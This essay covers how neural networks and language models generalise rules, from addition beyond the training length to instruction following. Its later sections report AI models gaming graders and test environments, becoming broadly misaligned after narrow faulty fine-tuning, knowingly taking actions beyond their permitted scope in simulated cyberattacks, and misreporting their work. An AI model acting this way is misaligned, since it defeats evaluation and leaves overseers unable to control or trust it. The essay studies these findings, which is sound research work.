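Addition is a convenient test of whether a system can carry a rule beyond its training examples. Every pair of whole numbers has exactly one correct sum, so the intended answer is clear. A tester can use numbers longer than any in the training data without changing the rule. A system that has learned to add column by column can treat an extra column like the others, while one that has learned patterns specific to short numbers may fail.

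### Sums longer than any in training

Barman and colleagues fine-tuned several small language models on 50,000 additions each. They capped the length of the numbers in training, then tested the models on numbers within that limit, one or two digits over it, and three or four digits over it. An answer counted as correct only if every digit was right.

| Model and input | Longest numbers in training | Within range | 1–2 digits longer | 3–4 digits longer |
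|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM-135M, plain text | 6 digits | 94.7% | 15.9% | 0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, plain text | 15 digits | 94.4% | 0.1% | 0% |
| Lucie-7B, plain text | 30 digits | 98.6% | 13.6% | 2.3% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, plain text | 20 digits | 76.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, number features | 20 digits | 98.5% | 73.4% | 10.4% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, position markers | 20 digits | 91.8% | 72.9% | 34.2% |

With plain text, Qwen3-0.6B got 76% of the sums right up to 20 digits and none right at 21 to 24. Occasional, independent errors in each column can't explain this drop, because at the error rate that produced the 76%, the model would still get about half or more of the longer sums right.

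The number features in the table combine extra inputs, which encode each number's size and its remainders when divided by powers of ten, with extra training to predict properties such as digit positions and carries. Position markers give the same label to digits that belong in the same column, such as the two tens digits. They raised accuracy at 23 and 24 digits from 0% to 34.2%, although they contain no instructions for adding or carrying. Barman and colleagues accept that transformers, the type of network behind current language models, can add numbers beyond their training range, but they credit most of the improvement to the inductive bias that the markers supply.

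They also trained a simple linear classifier, called a probe, to read the last digit of the sum from Llama-3.2-1B's internal state just before the model answered. The probe was right 12.7% of the time after plain training, barely above the 10% expected from guessing, and 84.8% after training with number features. But even with those features, the model got only 0.1% of sums right at three or four digits beyond its training range, so having the last digit in an easily readable form was not enough for it to add correctly there. The low probe score after plain training is harder to interpret, because that model added well within its range and may have held the digit in a form the probe could not read.

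### Why a new column is a problem

A much simpler task shows why a network may fail to recognize a familiar digit in a new position. In *Generalisation in Neural Networks Does not Require Feature Overlap*, Mitchell and Bowers (2021) trained networks to copy five-digit binary numbers. The 16 training examples were all even, so the last digit was always 0. The test used the 16 odd numbers. People usually copy these without difficulty, but an ordinary network got only 12% of them right. Training never adjusted the connections from the last input digit, because that input was always inactive. A convolutional network, which uses the same connection weights at every position, got all of them right.

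Shared weights were the right bias for copying but would be wrong for some other rules. The 16 examples also fit the rule "round down to the nearest even number". If that had been the intended rule, the convolutional network would have got every test case wrong.

*Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings* (McLeish, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) introduced the position markers that Barman and colleagues used. The markers number the digits of each operand, starting from the units digit. In training, the numbering starts at a random value between 1 and 100, the same for every number in the sum. A 20-digit number whose numbering starts at 100 uses markers 100 to 119, so the network learns to use markers that it will need for much longer numbers. Without the random start, a marker that first appeared at test time would be as useless as the untrained connections in the copying task.

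McLeish and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on 20 million sums of numbers with up to 20 digits and reached up to 99% accuracy on 100-digit sums. Barman and colleagues used a pretrained model and one four-hundredth as many examples, so their 34.2% result is not a limit on what transformers can learn.

Success of this kind can be fragile, though. McLeish and colleagues cite 2024 experiments in which Yongchao Zhou and colleagues trained models with another aid to alignment, letters that labelled each column. In another case of underspecification, accuracy ranged from near perfect at 100 digits to 0% at 90, depending only on the random seed, which sets the initial parameters and the order of the examples.

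Good performance within the training range does not indicate how a model will do outside it. *Recurrent Looped Transformer* (2026) compares six architectures that all reached 100% accuracy on sums of up to eight digits. At nine digits, the ordinary transformer predicted 58.6% of the answer tokens correctly, and at 32 digits all six architectures averaged between 14.9% and 16.8%. The test was lenient because it gave credit for single tokens and supplied the correct earlier part of the answer at each step.

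### Learning the procedure step by step

A person adding on paper can work on one column at a time because the rest of the sum is written down. Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026), in *Differentiable Exact Learning*, gave small networks a similar arrangement. Each network controls a marker on an unlimited grid. At each step, it reads the symbol in the marker's cell, writes a symbol there and moves the marker to another cell. They trained the networks on records of a correct program doing sums this way. The records included every symbol the program read or wrote and every move it made, but not its internal states.

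After training on 250 records of decimal sums with at most three digits, some of these networks could add 5,000-digit numbers, the longest tested. Adding two 5,000-digit numbers made entirely of nines took 50,070,010 consecutive correct actions. Success depended on the training schedule, and further training did not always help.

These networks could have learned a different rule. Papazov and colleagues built a controller for binary addition that reproduces every possible record up to the training length but stops too early on longer numbers. It needs 14 internal states, while the correct procedure needs 11. Some of the networks were large enough to represent this faulty controller, yet in each of two sets of six such networks, five reached the 5,000-digit limit. This fits the preference for simple rules described earlier, though the researchers leave open where that preference comes from.

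A test at 5,000 digits doesn't prove that a network is correct at every length. An earlier architecture, the Neural GPU, added random binary numbers 100 times longer than its training examples, but it failed in later tests when a carry had to travel through many columns. Random tests seldom include such cases. For a carry to pass through 20 given columns in binary, each column must contain one 0 and one 1, which happens in about one in a million random pairs of numbers.

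Papazov and colleagues proved that no general method can take any two such controllers and calculate a length so that, if the controllers agree up to that length, they must agree at all lengths. Proofs about particular controllers are still possible. The researchers extracted simple finite-state controllers from several trained networks and proved that these correctly add or multiply numbers of any length. The result applies to the networks themselves only if they keep behaving like the extracted controllers, which the researchers tested but did not prove.

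This is strong evidence that a system can learn a fully general rule from a small set of examples, but the network had a lot of help. The records showed each step of the procedure, the grid removed the problem of representing long numbers, and the researchers usually gave the network as many internal dimensions as the correct program had states.

Records of intermediate steps don't always help models apply a rule beyond the training range. Barman and colleagues trained small transformers to determine whether all the numbers so far in a list were positive, using lists of up to 40 numbers. Training on each step helped the models handle longer lists, but accuracy still collapsed when the lists were longer still.

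### Supplying the rule

If a model fails because it has inferred the wrong rule from its examples, giving it the right one should help. Barman and colleagues put a complete procedure for addition in the prompt. At each step, the model had to add the last digits of the two numbers and the carry, put the resulting digit at the front of the answer, and remove the last digits. For 95 + 17, this means writing 2 and carrying 1, then writing 1 and carrying 1, and putting the last carry in front to give 112. The model had to record every step before giving its answer.

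Qwen3-32B's accuracy on sums fell from 90% with five-digit numbers to 39% with 35-digit numbers, and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct's fell from 82% to 0%. Independent errors could account for much of Qwen's decline. If it has a 90% chance of getting five columns right, its chance of getting 35 right should be 0.9^7, or 48%. The same calculation predicts 25% for Llama, so its drop to 0% needs a further explanation.

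However, Qwen's correct answers rarely came from the procedure it wrote out. The paper's main text reports correct executions in 24 of its 90 correct five-digit sums, but the appendix reports no correct executions at all, even under more lenient scoring. In one example, 55900 + 40560, the model put a zero at the front of the answer at every step. Its final recorded state would have produced 100000, yet it gave the correct answer, 96460. Across all lengths, only 28 of its 594 correct sums matched the result its recorded steps would have produced.

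The supplied rule still seems to have affected the answers. At 35 digits, Qwen scored 39% with the rule, 26% when asked only for the sum, and 14% when asked to plan and calculate in its own way. The other models usually did worse with the rule than with the better of the other two prompts.

A test on geometry had similar results. Barman and colleagues gave models a criterion, such as the condition for three points to lie on a line, and asked them for a calculation and a yes/no answer. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct answered 80.0% of 500 questions correctly but gave a sound derivation for only 69.0%. For OLMo-2-32B, the figures were 57.4% and 17.6%. Half the correct answers were "yes", so guessing would score about 50%.

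*Language Models, Arithmetic, and Rule-following*, a post for a university course on the philosophy of AI, suggests that the reason teachers ask children to show their work is that the method is better evidence of mastery than the score. According to the post, this probably doesn't work for language models, because the written steps are only more output and may not reflect how the model reached its answer. Qwen's records support that view by showing that it did not carry out the procedure on paper, though they don't show what it did instead.

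The tested models had at most 70 billion parameters and were open-weight, meaning that anyone can download them. The researchers also turned off Qwen's "thinking" mode, in which it reasons at length before answering. The results are therefore weak evidence about the best current systems.

### Using a formula on new numbers

Barman and colleagues used word problems to test whether a model could take a rule from one situation and apply it in another. In one problem, a woman produces 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each. The model receives names for the quantities and has to write a formula for her income, which is (a − b − c)d. It then has to apply its formula to a laboratory that makes 347 ceramic blanks, uses 89 for testing and 53 for calibration, and sells the rest for $17 each. The correct answer is $3,485.

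On 214 pairs of problems, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-8B did almost equally well when they solved the second problem directly, scoring 91.6% and 90.2%. When they had to write a formula from the first problem and apply it to the second, they scored 86.9% and 72.0%. A benchmark that counted only direct answers would not have shown most of this difference.

The researchers then changed the second problem so that its largest quantity had 13 digits. Qwen3-32B's score fell to 43.5%, and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct's fell from 59.3% to 2.3%. OLMo-2-32B wrote the correct formula for about 78% of the problems but got none of the final answers right. Qwen3-32B wrote the correct formula in both conditions for 191 problems. It applied the formula correctly to 181 of them with the original numbers and to 90 with the large ones.

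Most of these failures were calculation errors, since the models had already written the correct formula. A rounded decimal was also marked wrong when the exact answer was a fraction such as 1/3. The drop is evidence that the models could not reliably evaluate their formulas on large numbers, but much weaker evidence that they did not understand how the quantities were related.

### Misreading, slipping and not having the rule

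A system can fail on a long sum because it misreads the numbers, makes a slip in the calculation, or has no general procedure for adding. Barman and colleagues acknowledge that their training study does not fully separate problems representing long numbers from problems applying the rule.

In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked several leading models of 2025, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to add two numbers and write only the answer. Accuracy fell well below 100% as the numbers grew from 1 to 100 digits, and most models already made a noticeable share of errors at 20 digits. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested.

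Two kinds of error accounted for 62.9% of GPT-5's mistakes, 87.9% of Claude's and 92.4% of Gemini's. In a misalignment, the answer matches the sum you would get if one number were shifted a few places left or right. In a close carry error, the model carries when a column adds up to 9 or fails to carry when it adds up to 10. Misalignment looks like a problem with reading the numbers. GPT-5 receives digits in groups of three, starting from the left, and was more accurate when the number of digits was a multiple of three.

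Close carry errors look more like slips. Bie and colleagues found that they were largely consistent with a fixed chance p of error in each borderline column (one that adds up to 9 or 10), so the probability of getting n such columns right is (1 − p)^n. A random 100-digit sum has about 19 borderline columns, so a model with a 2% chance of error in each would get about a third of these sums wrong.

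An experiment by Barman and colleagues shows how much the answer format can affect a model's accuracy. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct rules consisting of up to five operations, such as doubling a number and then subtracting another. The model was right 27.5% of the time when it had to give only the final number, and 97.2% of the time when it wrote down the intermediate results. It did 99.6% of the individual calculations correctly when they appeared alone. The model could therefore apply the rules, even though the 27.5% score alone might suggest otherwise.

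A test can also make the calculation longer without making the numbers longer. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) gives a model a dictionary that assigns common words numbers between −99 and 99. On each turn, the model receives some of these words and has to add their values to a running total. The prompt supplies both the facts and the plan, so an error is more likely to come from carrying out the steps than from not knowing the rule. Models were much more accurate when they only had to look up values or only had to add them.

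### What models compute inside

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how four language models solve short arithmetic problems such as 226 − 68. They replaced the activity of one part of the network with its activity on a different problem and measured the effect on the answer. About 1.5% of the neurons in each relevant layer were enough to account for most of the models' performance.

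Most of these neurons responded to simple patterns. One was active in subtractions whose result was between 150 and 180, and it raised the probability of answers in that range. Others responded to patterns such as an even first number. Several patterns together can determine the answer, though no single one does. If one neuron raises the probability of answers between 150 and 180, another raises it for answers between 140 and 160, and a third raises it for answers that end in 8, only 158 is raised by all three.

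Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics". To check whether the neurons mattered, they switched off those whose patterns applied to a given problem. Accuracy fell much more than when they switched off the same number of neurons with unrelated patterns. In one model whose training history was available, the heuristics developed gradually and were the main source of correct answers from early on, so they had not replaced an earlier method.

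The study covered problems in which each number and the result fit in a single token, which in one of the models meant a limit of about 1,000. The researchers note that models that read one digit at a time might work differently. The study also tested only answers given without written steps, so it is good evidence about how these models answer small arithmetic problems directly, but not about how a model works through a long sum step by step.

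A simple heuristic can closely resemble the rule for addition when the numbers are short. According to *The Lookahead Limitation* (2025), language models that write a sum from left to right predict whether there will be a carry from a limited number of the following digits. This works for 147 + 291, because the tens digits add up to 13 and there must be a carry. It fails for 147 + 255, because the tens digits add up to 9 and the carry depends on the units.

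Suppose a system adds numbers by carrying into a column always and only when the two digits in the column to its right add up to 10 or more. With random digits, it would get about 91% of three-digit sums right, 40% of 20-digit sums and fewer than 1% of 100-digit sums. A test on three-digit numbers would suggest that it had nearly learned to add, though it cannot pass a carry through a column whose digits add up to 9.

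Models show similar signs of learning only part of the rule for multiplication. *Language Models are Symbolic Learners in Arithmetic* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2024) found that models quickly learned the first and last digits of a product but struggled with the middle ones. The last digit depends only on the last digits of the two numbers, whereas a middle digit can depend on nearly all of their digits. In *Shattered Compositionality* (2026), small transformers that learned to add four numbers mastered the highest digits first, while people calculate the lowest digits first.

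*Addition in Four Movements* (2025) cites a finding that a transformer with just two layers can learn the ordinary method of adding columns and carrying, which suggests that transformers aren't limited to heuristics. It also cites tests in which large models that were good at addition did poorly when unfamiliar symbols replaced the digits. Which mechanism a model learns seems to depend on its architecture, its training data and how it reads numbers, so researchers have to examine each model to find out.

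### Writing a program to apply the rule

A language model can write a short program to do addition and have other software run it. Python, for example, can add whole numbers of any length that fit in the computer's memory. When Bie and colleagues let Gemini 2.5 Pro use programs this way, it did much better than the models without this option. Its remaining mistakes occurred when it did not use the tool or copied the result incorrectly.

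The combined system can therefore match the intended rule over a far wider range than the model alone. Its correct answers are evidence that the model recognised a case of addition and expressed the rule in a general form, but not that the network can carry out the steps itself. Similarly, a person's correct answers with a calculator don't show that she can do long multiplication by hand.

Whether this counts as learning the rule depends on what users want from the system. A bank that needs correct totals can ignore which component does the adding, but it needs to know how often the model fails to use the program, passes it the wrong numbers or chooses the wrong operation. Using the program correctly is a learned behaviour, and like any other it can fail on unfamiliar cases.

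### Results in advanced mathematics

Language models that make mistakes in long sums can solve very difficult mathematical problems. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. The tier has 43 problems, each requiring a different combination of methods. A high score is good evidence that a model can select and combine rules in unfamiliar situations. It is hard to see how a system limited to patterns in short sums could do this.

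A score on 43 problems is weak evidence of how reliably a model applies one rule as the cases grow longer, and a correct final answer doesn't show how the model reached it. Mistakes in 100-digit sums done without written working don't show that a model lacks the concept of addition, since most mathematicians would make mistakes under the same conditions.

A proof is more informative than a final answer because it has to cover every case and others can check each step. GPT-6 Astra proved that the controllers extracted by Papazov and colleagues work for numbers of any length. The researchers verified the proofs, and software checked the parts that involve a finite number of steps. Astra had to reason correctly about a procedure that can add millions of digits, but it did not have to carry out the procedure itself. Tests of long addition do not measure this kind of reasoning.

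## Rules given to language models in words

A bank can give a language model its rule in a sentence, such as "approve an application only if the applicant has a steady income and no unpaid debts". The model then doesn't have to infer the rule from labelled applications. But it learned to follow written rules from examples too, and those examples can be too few, too narrow or wrongly labelled.

### How a model learns to obey

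Pretraining teaches a model to continue text. The model learns much of what it needs to interpret an instruction, but it may follow a question with more questions, as if continuing a list of exam questions. Developers therefore train it further, usually in three stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to predict good responses to sample requests. In preference training, people or other models compare pairs of answers, and the model is trained to make the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable. The grader may be a model that predicts people's ratings or, when a rule is easy to check, a short program.

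Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, measured the effect of these stages on Tülu 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters. They used two tests of whether a model follows constraints that a program can check. IFEval, the most popular, has 25 types of constraint, such as a maximum number of sentences. Their own test, IFBench, has 58 new types, such as keeping a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions. AlpacaEval 2 measures the general quality of answers.

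| Training completed | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 72.8 | 20.7 | 12.4 |
| Preference training | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| Reinforcement learning | 82.4 | 28.9 | 34.5 |
| Preference training, then extra training on constraints | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |

The last row shows a version that Pyatkin and colleagues trained with rewards for satisfying constraints. They used the IFEval types and 29 others, none of which appear in IFBench, so the rise from 25.5 to 44.6 is evidence that the model learned something about constraints in general. It still did far better on the types used in training.

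Leading models of early 2025 showed a similar gap. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50% on IFBench, whereas many models, some of them small, scored above 80% on IFEval. Pyatkin and colleagues conclude that most models overfit to the types of constraint in IFEval. Overfitting probably explains part of the gap, but the researchers also chose difficult constraints for IFBench, so the gap doesn't measure overfitting alone.

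Models trained with several constraints per request did better on both tests, even when they trained with more constraints per request than the tests contained. Models consistently did worse when the numbers in their training constraints fell outside the test range (for example, training on limits of 20 to 40 sentences and testing on limits of 1 to 20) than when they trained on the test range itself. Models trained on a wider range that included the test range did as well or better.

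### Satisfying the grader

The extra training on constraints also lowered the model's score for general quality, from 33.5 to 21.3. In one example, the model was asked how much a flower shop should cut its prices to maximise profit, in an answer with certain keywords, highlighted sections and at least 972 words. It repeated the highlighted keywords over and over and did not solve the problem. The grader had checked only the constraints, so training did not reward the model for also answering the question.

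Researchers call this reward hacking, which means earning a high score in a way the grader's designers did not intend. The grader stands in for the intended rule, much as labels do in supervised learning, and training favours whatever scores well. Pyatkin and colleagues tried to fix this by adding a second grader, a model that predicts people's preferences. An answer that satisfied the constraints earned a bonus if the second grader also rated it highly, and a deduction if not. The quality score recovered to 31.6, but the IFBench score was only 30, so most of the improvement on new constraints was lost.

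Human ratings can also reward the wrong behavior. In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o more sycophantic, contrary to the company's published rules. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI attributed this to how it had weighted feedback signals. If people tend to prefer answers that agree with them, their ratings are another case of biased labels.

Reward hacking makes it harder to measure what a model can do. In June 2026, the evaluation organisation METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to estimate its time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes 50% of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The model often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting flaws in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested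 with the same basic set-up.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR does not regard any of these estimates as robust. Its standard method counts cheating as failure, which is reasonable if the intended rule is to solve the task within its limits. But a model that cheated might have been able to solve the task honestly, so 11.3 hours could understate its ability. Counting cheating as success credits the model with solving tasks it may only have found a way around. METR also notes that a task's wording can affect how often a model cheats, so different instructions might have produced different figures.

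### When a narrow fault spreads

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues found that training a model on faulty answers to one kind of task can change its behaviour in many others. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws that the users had not asked for and the answers did not mention. The resulting model sometimes praised dictators or gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports the rate of such answers as 20% on eight selected questions and 6% on 48 questions that the researchers had fixed in advance.

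This phenomenon, known as emergent misalignment, doesn't depend on code. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) lists replications with bad medical advice and examples of reward hacking. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7%. The model's behavior also depends on the kind of fault in the training data. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites a finding that models trained on insecure code tend to seek control and violate privacy, while models trained on incorrect advice recommend harmful things directly.

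As with goal misgeneralisation, more than one rule fits the training data. Every example is consistent with both "write insecure code" and "act against the user's interests", and the second rule has consequences far outside programming. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* cites evidence that the broad change in behaviour is easier for a model to learn. If so, this is another case in which a preference for simple solutions leads away from the rule the examples seem to illustrate.

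Researchers still disagree about why the broad change is easier. One explanation is that the flawed code is evidence about what sort of author is writing, so training on it changes how the model represents its author, and this affects every conversation because the model always represents an author. Another is that training on insecure code adjusts parameters that also happen to govern unrelated answers.

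Nadaf looked for a representation of a text's author in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. He had the model read the same answers twice, once after their author was described as reckless and once after the author was described as careful, and recorded the difference in its internal activity. This difference was similar across four unrelated subjects. Removing this pattern of activity throughout a fine-tuning run reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, and adding it to a model with no harmful fine-tuning made up to 45.4% of answers misaligned.

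This supports the first account, because the pattern existed before the harmful training began. However, removing the pattern also stopped the model from learning the narrow fault, so the experiment does not show that the broad change can be separated from the narrow one. Nadaf also found that a first training step on ordinary chat pushed the model towards misaligned answers slightly more than one on insecure code did. This is hard to explain if the push reflects only evidence of a bad author.

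### The same conduct under a different description

Betley and colleagues also trained models on the same insecure code but changed the requests so that users asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as a lesson on computer security. The broad misalignment largely disappeared. Because the answers were the same, the difference had to come from the requests.

If training works like inference about who wrote the examples, it could matter whether the user asked for flawed code. Suppose a malicious assistant would put a security flaw in half of its programs and a helpful one would do so by mistake in 1%. Each flawed program that nobody asked for then multiplies the odds of malice by 50, so four of them turn odds of a million to one against into about six to one in favour. If the user asked for flawed code, both assistants would supply it, and the odds would not change. Training could have a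 similar effect even if the network calculates nothing like this.

Anthropic applied the idea to reward hacking in a November 2025 study by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues. According to Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) in *Conditional misalignment*, models that learned to cheat their graders during realistic reinforcement learning also became misaligned in other ways, but this wider misalignment fell by 75% to 90% when the training prompts described the cheating as acceptable. It fell even though the test prompts did not repeat the description. MacDiarmid and colleagues suggest that the description breaks an association, learned in pretraining, between cheating and other bad conduct.

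This technique is called inoculation prompting, and Dubiński and colleagues show that standard test questions can make it look more effective than it is. GPT-4.1 models trained on the insecure code paired with legitimate requests gave almost no misaligned answers to standard questions. When the questions were worded like the training requests, 7.1% of answers were misaligned, compared with almost none from models trained on secure code. GPT-4o showed no clear effect of this kind, with a rate of 0.3%. In Nadaf's smaller model, the legitimate framing did not help even on standard questions, where misalignment rates were 4.5% to 8.0% with it and 1.8% to 5.2% without it.

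In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on a small number of answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, mixed with ordinary data, under an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying. Most of the resulting models rarely or never identified themselves as Hitler without the instruction, but nearly always did with it. The opposite instruction, never to adopt unexpected characters, also produced the Hitler persona at substantial rates. The models had evidently learned a shortcut, responding partly to the instruction's wording instead of its meaning. The results varied widely between training runs, and models trained with a different instruction adopted the persona only in response to close copies of that instruction.

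Adding good examples can hide a fault in the same way. GPT-4o trained on 90% insecure code and 10% ordinary helpful answers gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time on standard questions, but 25.0% of the time when told to format its answers like code. With only 20% insecure code, the rate for code-formatted answers was still 22.3%. The helpful examples rule out "always act badly" but not "act badly when the context looks like code". Later training on 10,000 helpful answers worked better, reducing the rate in code-like contexts to 0.41%.

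One objection is that nobody trains a real product on a single narrow fault. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* cites work that makes this criticism and recommends mixing in benign data. The results with mixed data partly answer the objection, because accidental faults in a large training set would also be surrounded by good examples. But Dubiński and colleagues used small-scale fine-tuning, not full reinforcement learning, and some features of realistic training seem to reduce misalignment. When given the exact instruction used in training, their GPT-4.1 models were misaligned 11.6% of the time if they had been trained on their own answers and 21.6% if they had been trained on another model's.

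Anthropic's study also shows the effect of a gap in the training data. After further safety training on chat-like prompts, misalignment disappeared from chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained on some tests where the model used tools to carry out tasks.

### How well models keep to published rules

Some developers publish the rules they want their models to follow. Ahmed and colleagues tested 16 models against rules from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, with 20 prompts for each rule. When a model from the same developer judged the answers, the compliance scores were 0.816 for Anthropic, 0.759 for OpenAI and 0.64 for Google. These scores don't estimate how often models break the rules in ordinary use, because the researchers selected prompts that would produce both compliant and non-compliant answers. The Google rules came from a 2022 paper on Sparrow, an earlier chatbot, so Google's newer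 models may not have been trained to follow them.

The judges were sometimes wrong. Under one OpenAI rule, models should try to prevent imminent harm but give only generic advice with a disclaimer. Judges marked several models as non-compliant for explaining how to perform CPR, which the emergency required. Ahmed and colleagues attribute this to the rule's imprecise wording and to judges that applied it literally rather than as intended. If a developer used such a judge to grade responses in training, models could learn to withhold useful help in emergencies.

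OpenAI later published its own, broader test. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes 596 prompts that cover every text-related section of the company's rules. In one, a developer has told the model to respond only with a single haiku, and a user asks for three to choose from. To comply with the rules, the model must write only one, because the developer's instruction has priority.

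| Model | Compliance |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72% |
| OpenAI o3 | 80% |
| GPT-5 Instant | 82% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 89% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 87% |

The improvement since GPT-4o is too large to be chance, but it is partly due to changes in the rules since OpenAI trained the older models. The difference between 89% and 87% could be noise. GPT-5 Thinking, the model with the highest score, was also the grader and may have scored answers like its own too highly. Guo and Wolfe checked the grading criteria against human labels, which makes a large error less likely. They also warn that the prompts are mostly simple, everyday requests and are not weighted by importance, so the absolute scores mean little.

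Developers also report on compliance in system cards, which describe how they tested a new model. In its system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports high adherence to its published rules. When the company monitored its internal use of the model, it found attempts to get around restrictions or access a service illegitimately in fewer than 0.01% of completions. A rate just below that would still mean nearly 1,000 attempts in ten million completions. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, but cautions that a model may behave differently when it can tell it is being tested. GovAI's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* finds significant gaps in the public evidence on whether models follow their developers' rules.

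### Understanding an instruction and acting on it

A model that writes three haikus in the example above may have misjudged which instruction had priority, or it may have represented the priority correctly and still produced what the user asked for. Both count as the same failure in a compliance score, but they need different remedies. Clearer wording or more varied examples might correct a misunderstanding. If the model already interprets the instruction correctly, training has to make that interpretation have more influence on its output.

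A model may also break a rule because it lacks the skill to follow it. It can interpret "keep a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions" correctly and then miscount, just as models given a full procedure for addition often failed to carry it out.

Tests with impossible coding problems make it easier to separate these causes. No honest solution exists, so a model can pass only by cheating, and it can comply by reporting that it failed. According to *Section 4a*, a summary of an Anthropic system card, Claude Mythos Preview cheated on 37.5% of these problems without an instruction against it and on 20.0% with one. For Claude Opus 4.6, the rates were 45.0% and 37.5%. The instruction evidently reduced cheating in both models. Complying takes no special skill, so the remaining cases probably come from misunderstanding or from the incentive to pass, but the rates alone don't show which.

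The UK's AI Security Institute has more direct evidence from simulated cybersecurity tasks with GPT-6 Astra. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that the model sometimes recognized that an action was outside its permitted scope and took it anyway, reasoning that it was harmless or not explicitly forbidden. In some tests it attacked simulated targets even though its instructions said that anything not listed was out of scope. Written reasoning may not show what caused an action, but in these cases the model identified the limit before crossing it, so it probably did not misunderstand the instruction.

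Astra completed an unauthorised attack in 29.2% of these simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI found that Astra stays within its scope better than Sol, but its simulation used everyday coding tasks, while the institute tested cyberattacks with the usual safeguards switched off. Both findings can be true, because a model can improve on average and get worse in a particular kind of case, as the worst-group accuracy results showed for image classifiers. Completing an attack also takes skill, so some of the increase may reflect greater ability rather than a greater tendency to exceed the limits. The institute adds that the model may have behaved differently because it recognised the simulation.

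OpenAI found related problems in the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, and shelved its planned October release. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, as saying that the model fell short on "staying within scope and authorisation" and on how it reported its work to users. In some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done.

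Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that the model had become better at finishing tasks instead of stopping short. Jain said it was difficult to balance pushing through obstacles with staying within the permitted scope. A grader that rewards finished tasks without checking how the model finished them could produce this pattern. That is only one possible explanation, and OpenAI planned to investigate the cause.

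## How human learners cope with limited and biased evidence

A child who hears her parents call several animals "dog" has a finite set of examples that also fit a rule that counts foxes as dogs. The people around her sometimes use the word wrongly, and most of her examples come from one neighbourhood. Human learners therefore also face underdetermination, noise and dataset bias, yet almost all children learn their language.

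### The number game

In *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning*, the psychologist Joshua Tenenbaum studied how people choose among rules that fit the same examples. Eight people saw one or more random members of a hidden set of numbers from 1 to 100, then rated how likely each of 30 other numbers was to belong to the set.

After seeing only 16, people gave most numbers similar ratings, but rated numbers such as 8 and 17 slightly higher. After seeing 16, 8, 2 and 64, they rated powers of two near 1 and all other numbers near 0. After seeing 16, 23, 19 and 20, they accepted numbers close to the examples.

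The numbers 16, 8, 2 and 64 also fit "even numbers". Tenenbaum explains why people prefer "powers of two" by what he calls the size principle. If the examples are random draws from a concept with k members, each particular draw has a probability of 1/k. There are six powers of two in the range (2 to 64) and fifty even numbers, so the four examples are

(1/6)^4 ÷ (1/50)^4 = (50/6)^4 ≈ 4,800

times as probable under "powers of two". After a single example the ratio is only about 8, so it makes sense to keep several concepts in mind.

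The size principle can't by itself explain why people choose "powers of two". "Powers of two except 4 and 32" also fits the examples and has four members instead of six, so the principle favours it by (6/4)^4, or about 5 to 1. People ignore this rule because of an inductive bias: they find it implausible from the start. Tenenbaum's model builds in this bias by limiting the candidates to 5,083 concepts, which include simple arithmetic properties and intervals but no rules with arbitrary exceptions.

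The model averages the predictions of all the candidate concepts, weighted by their probability. It accounted for 91% of the variation in people's ratings, compared with 74% for a version without the size principle and 47% for one that always chose the smallest concept that fitted. Eight people is a small sample, and Tenenbaum chose the candidates himself, so the result supports the general form of the explanation more strongly than it supports his particular list of candidates.

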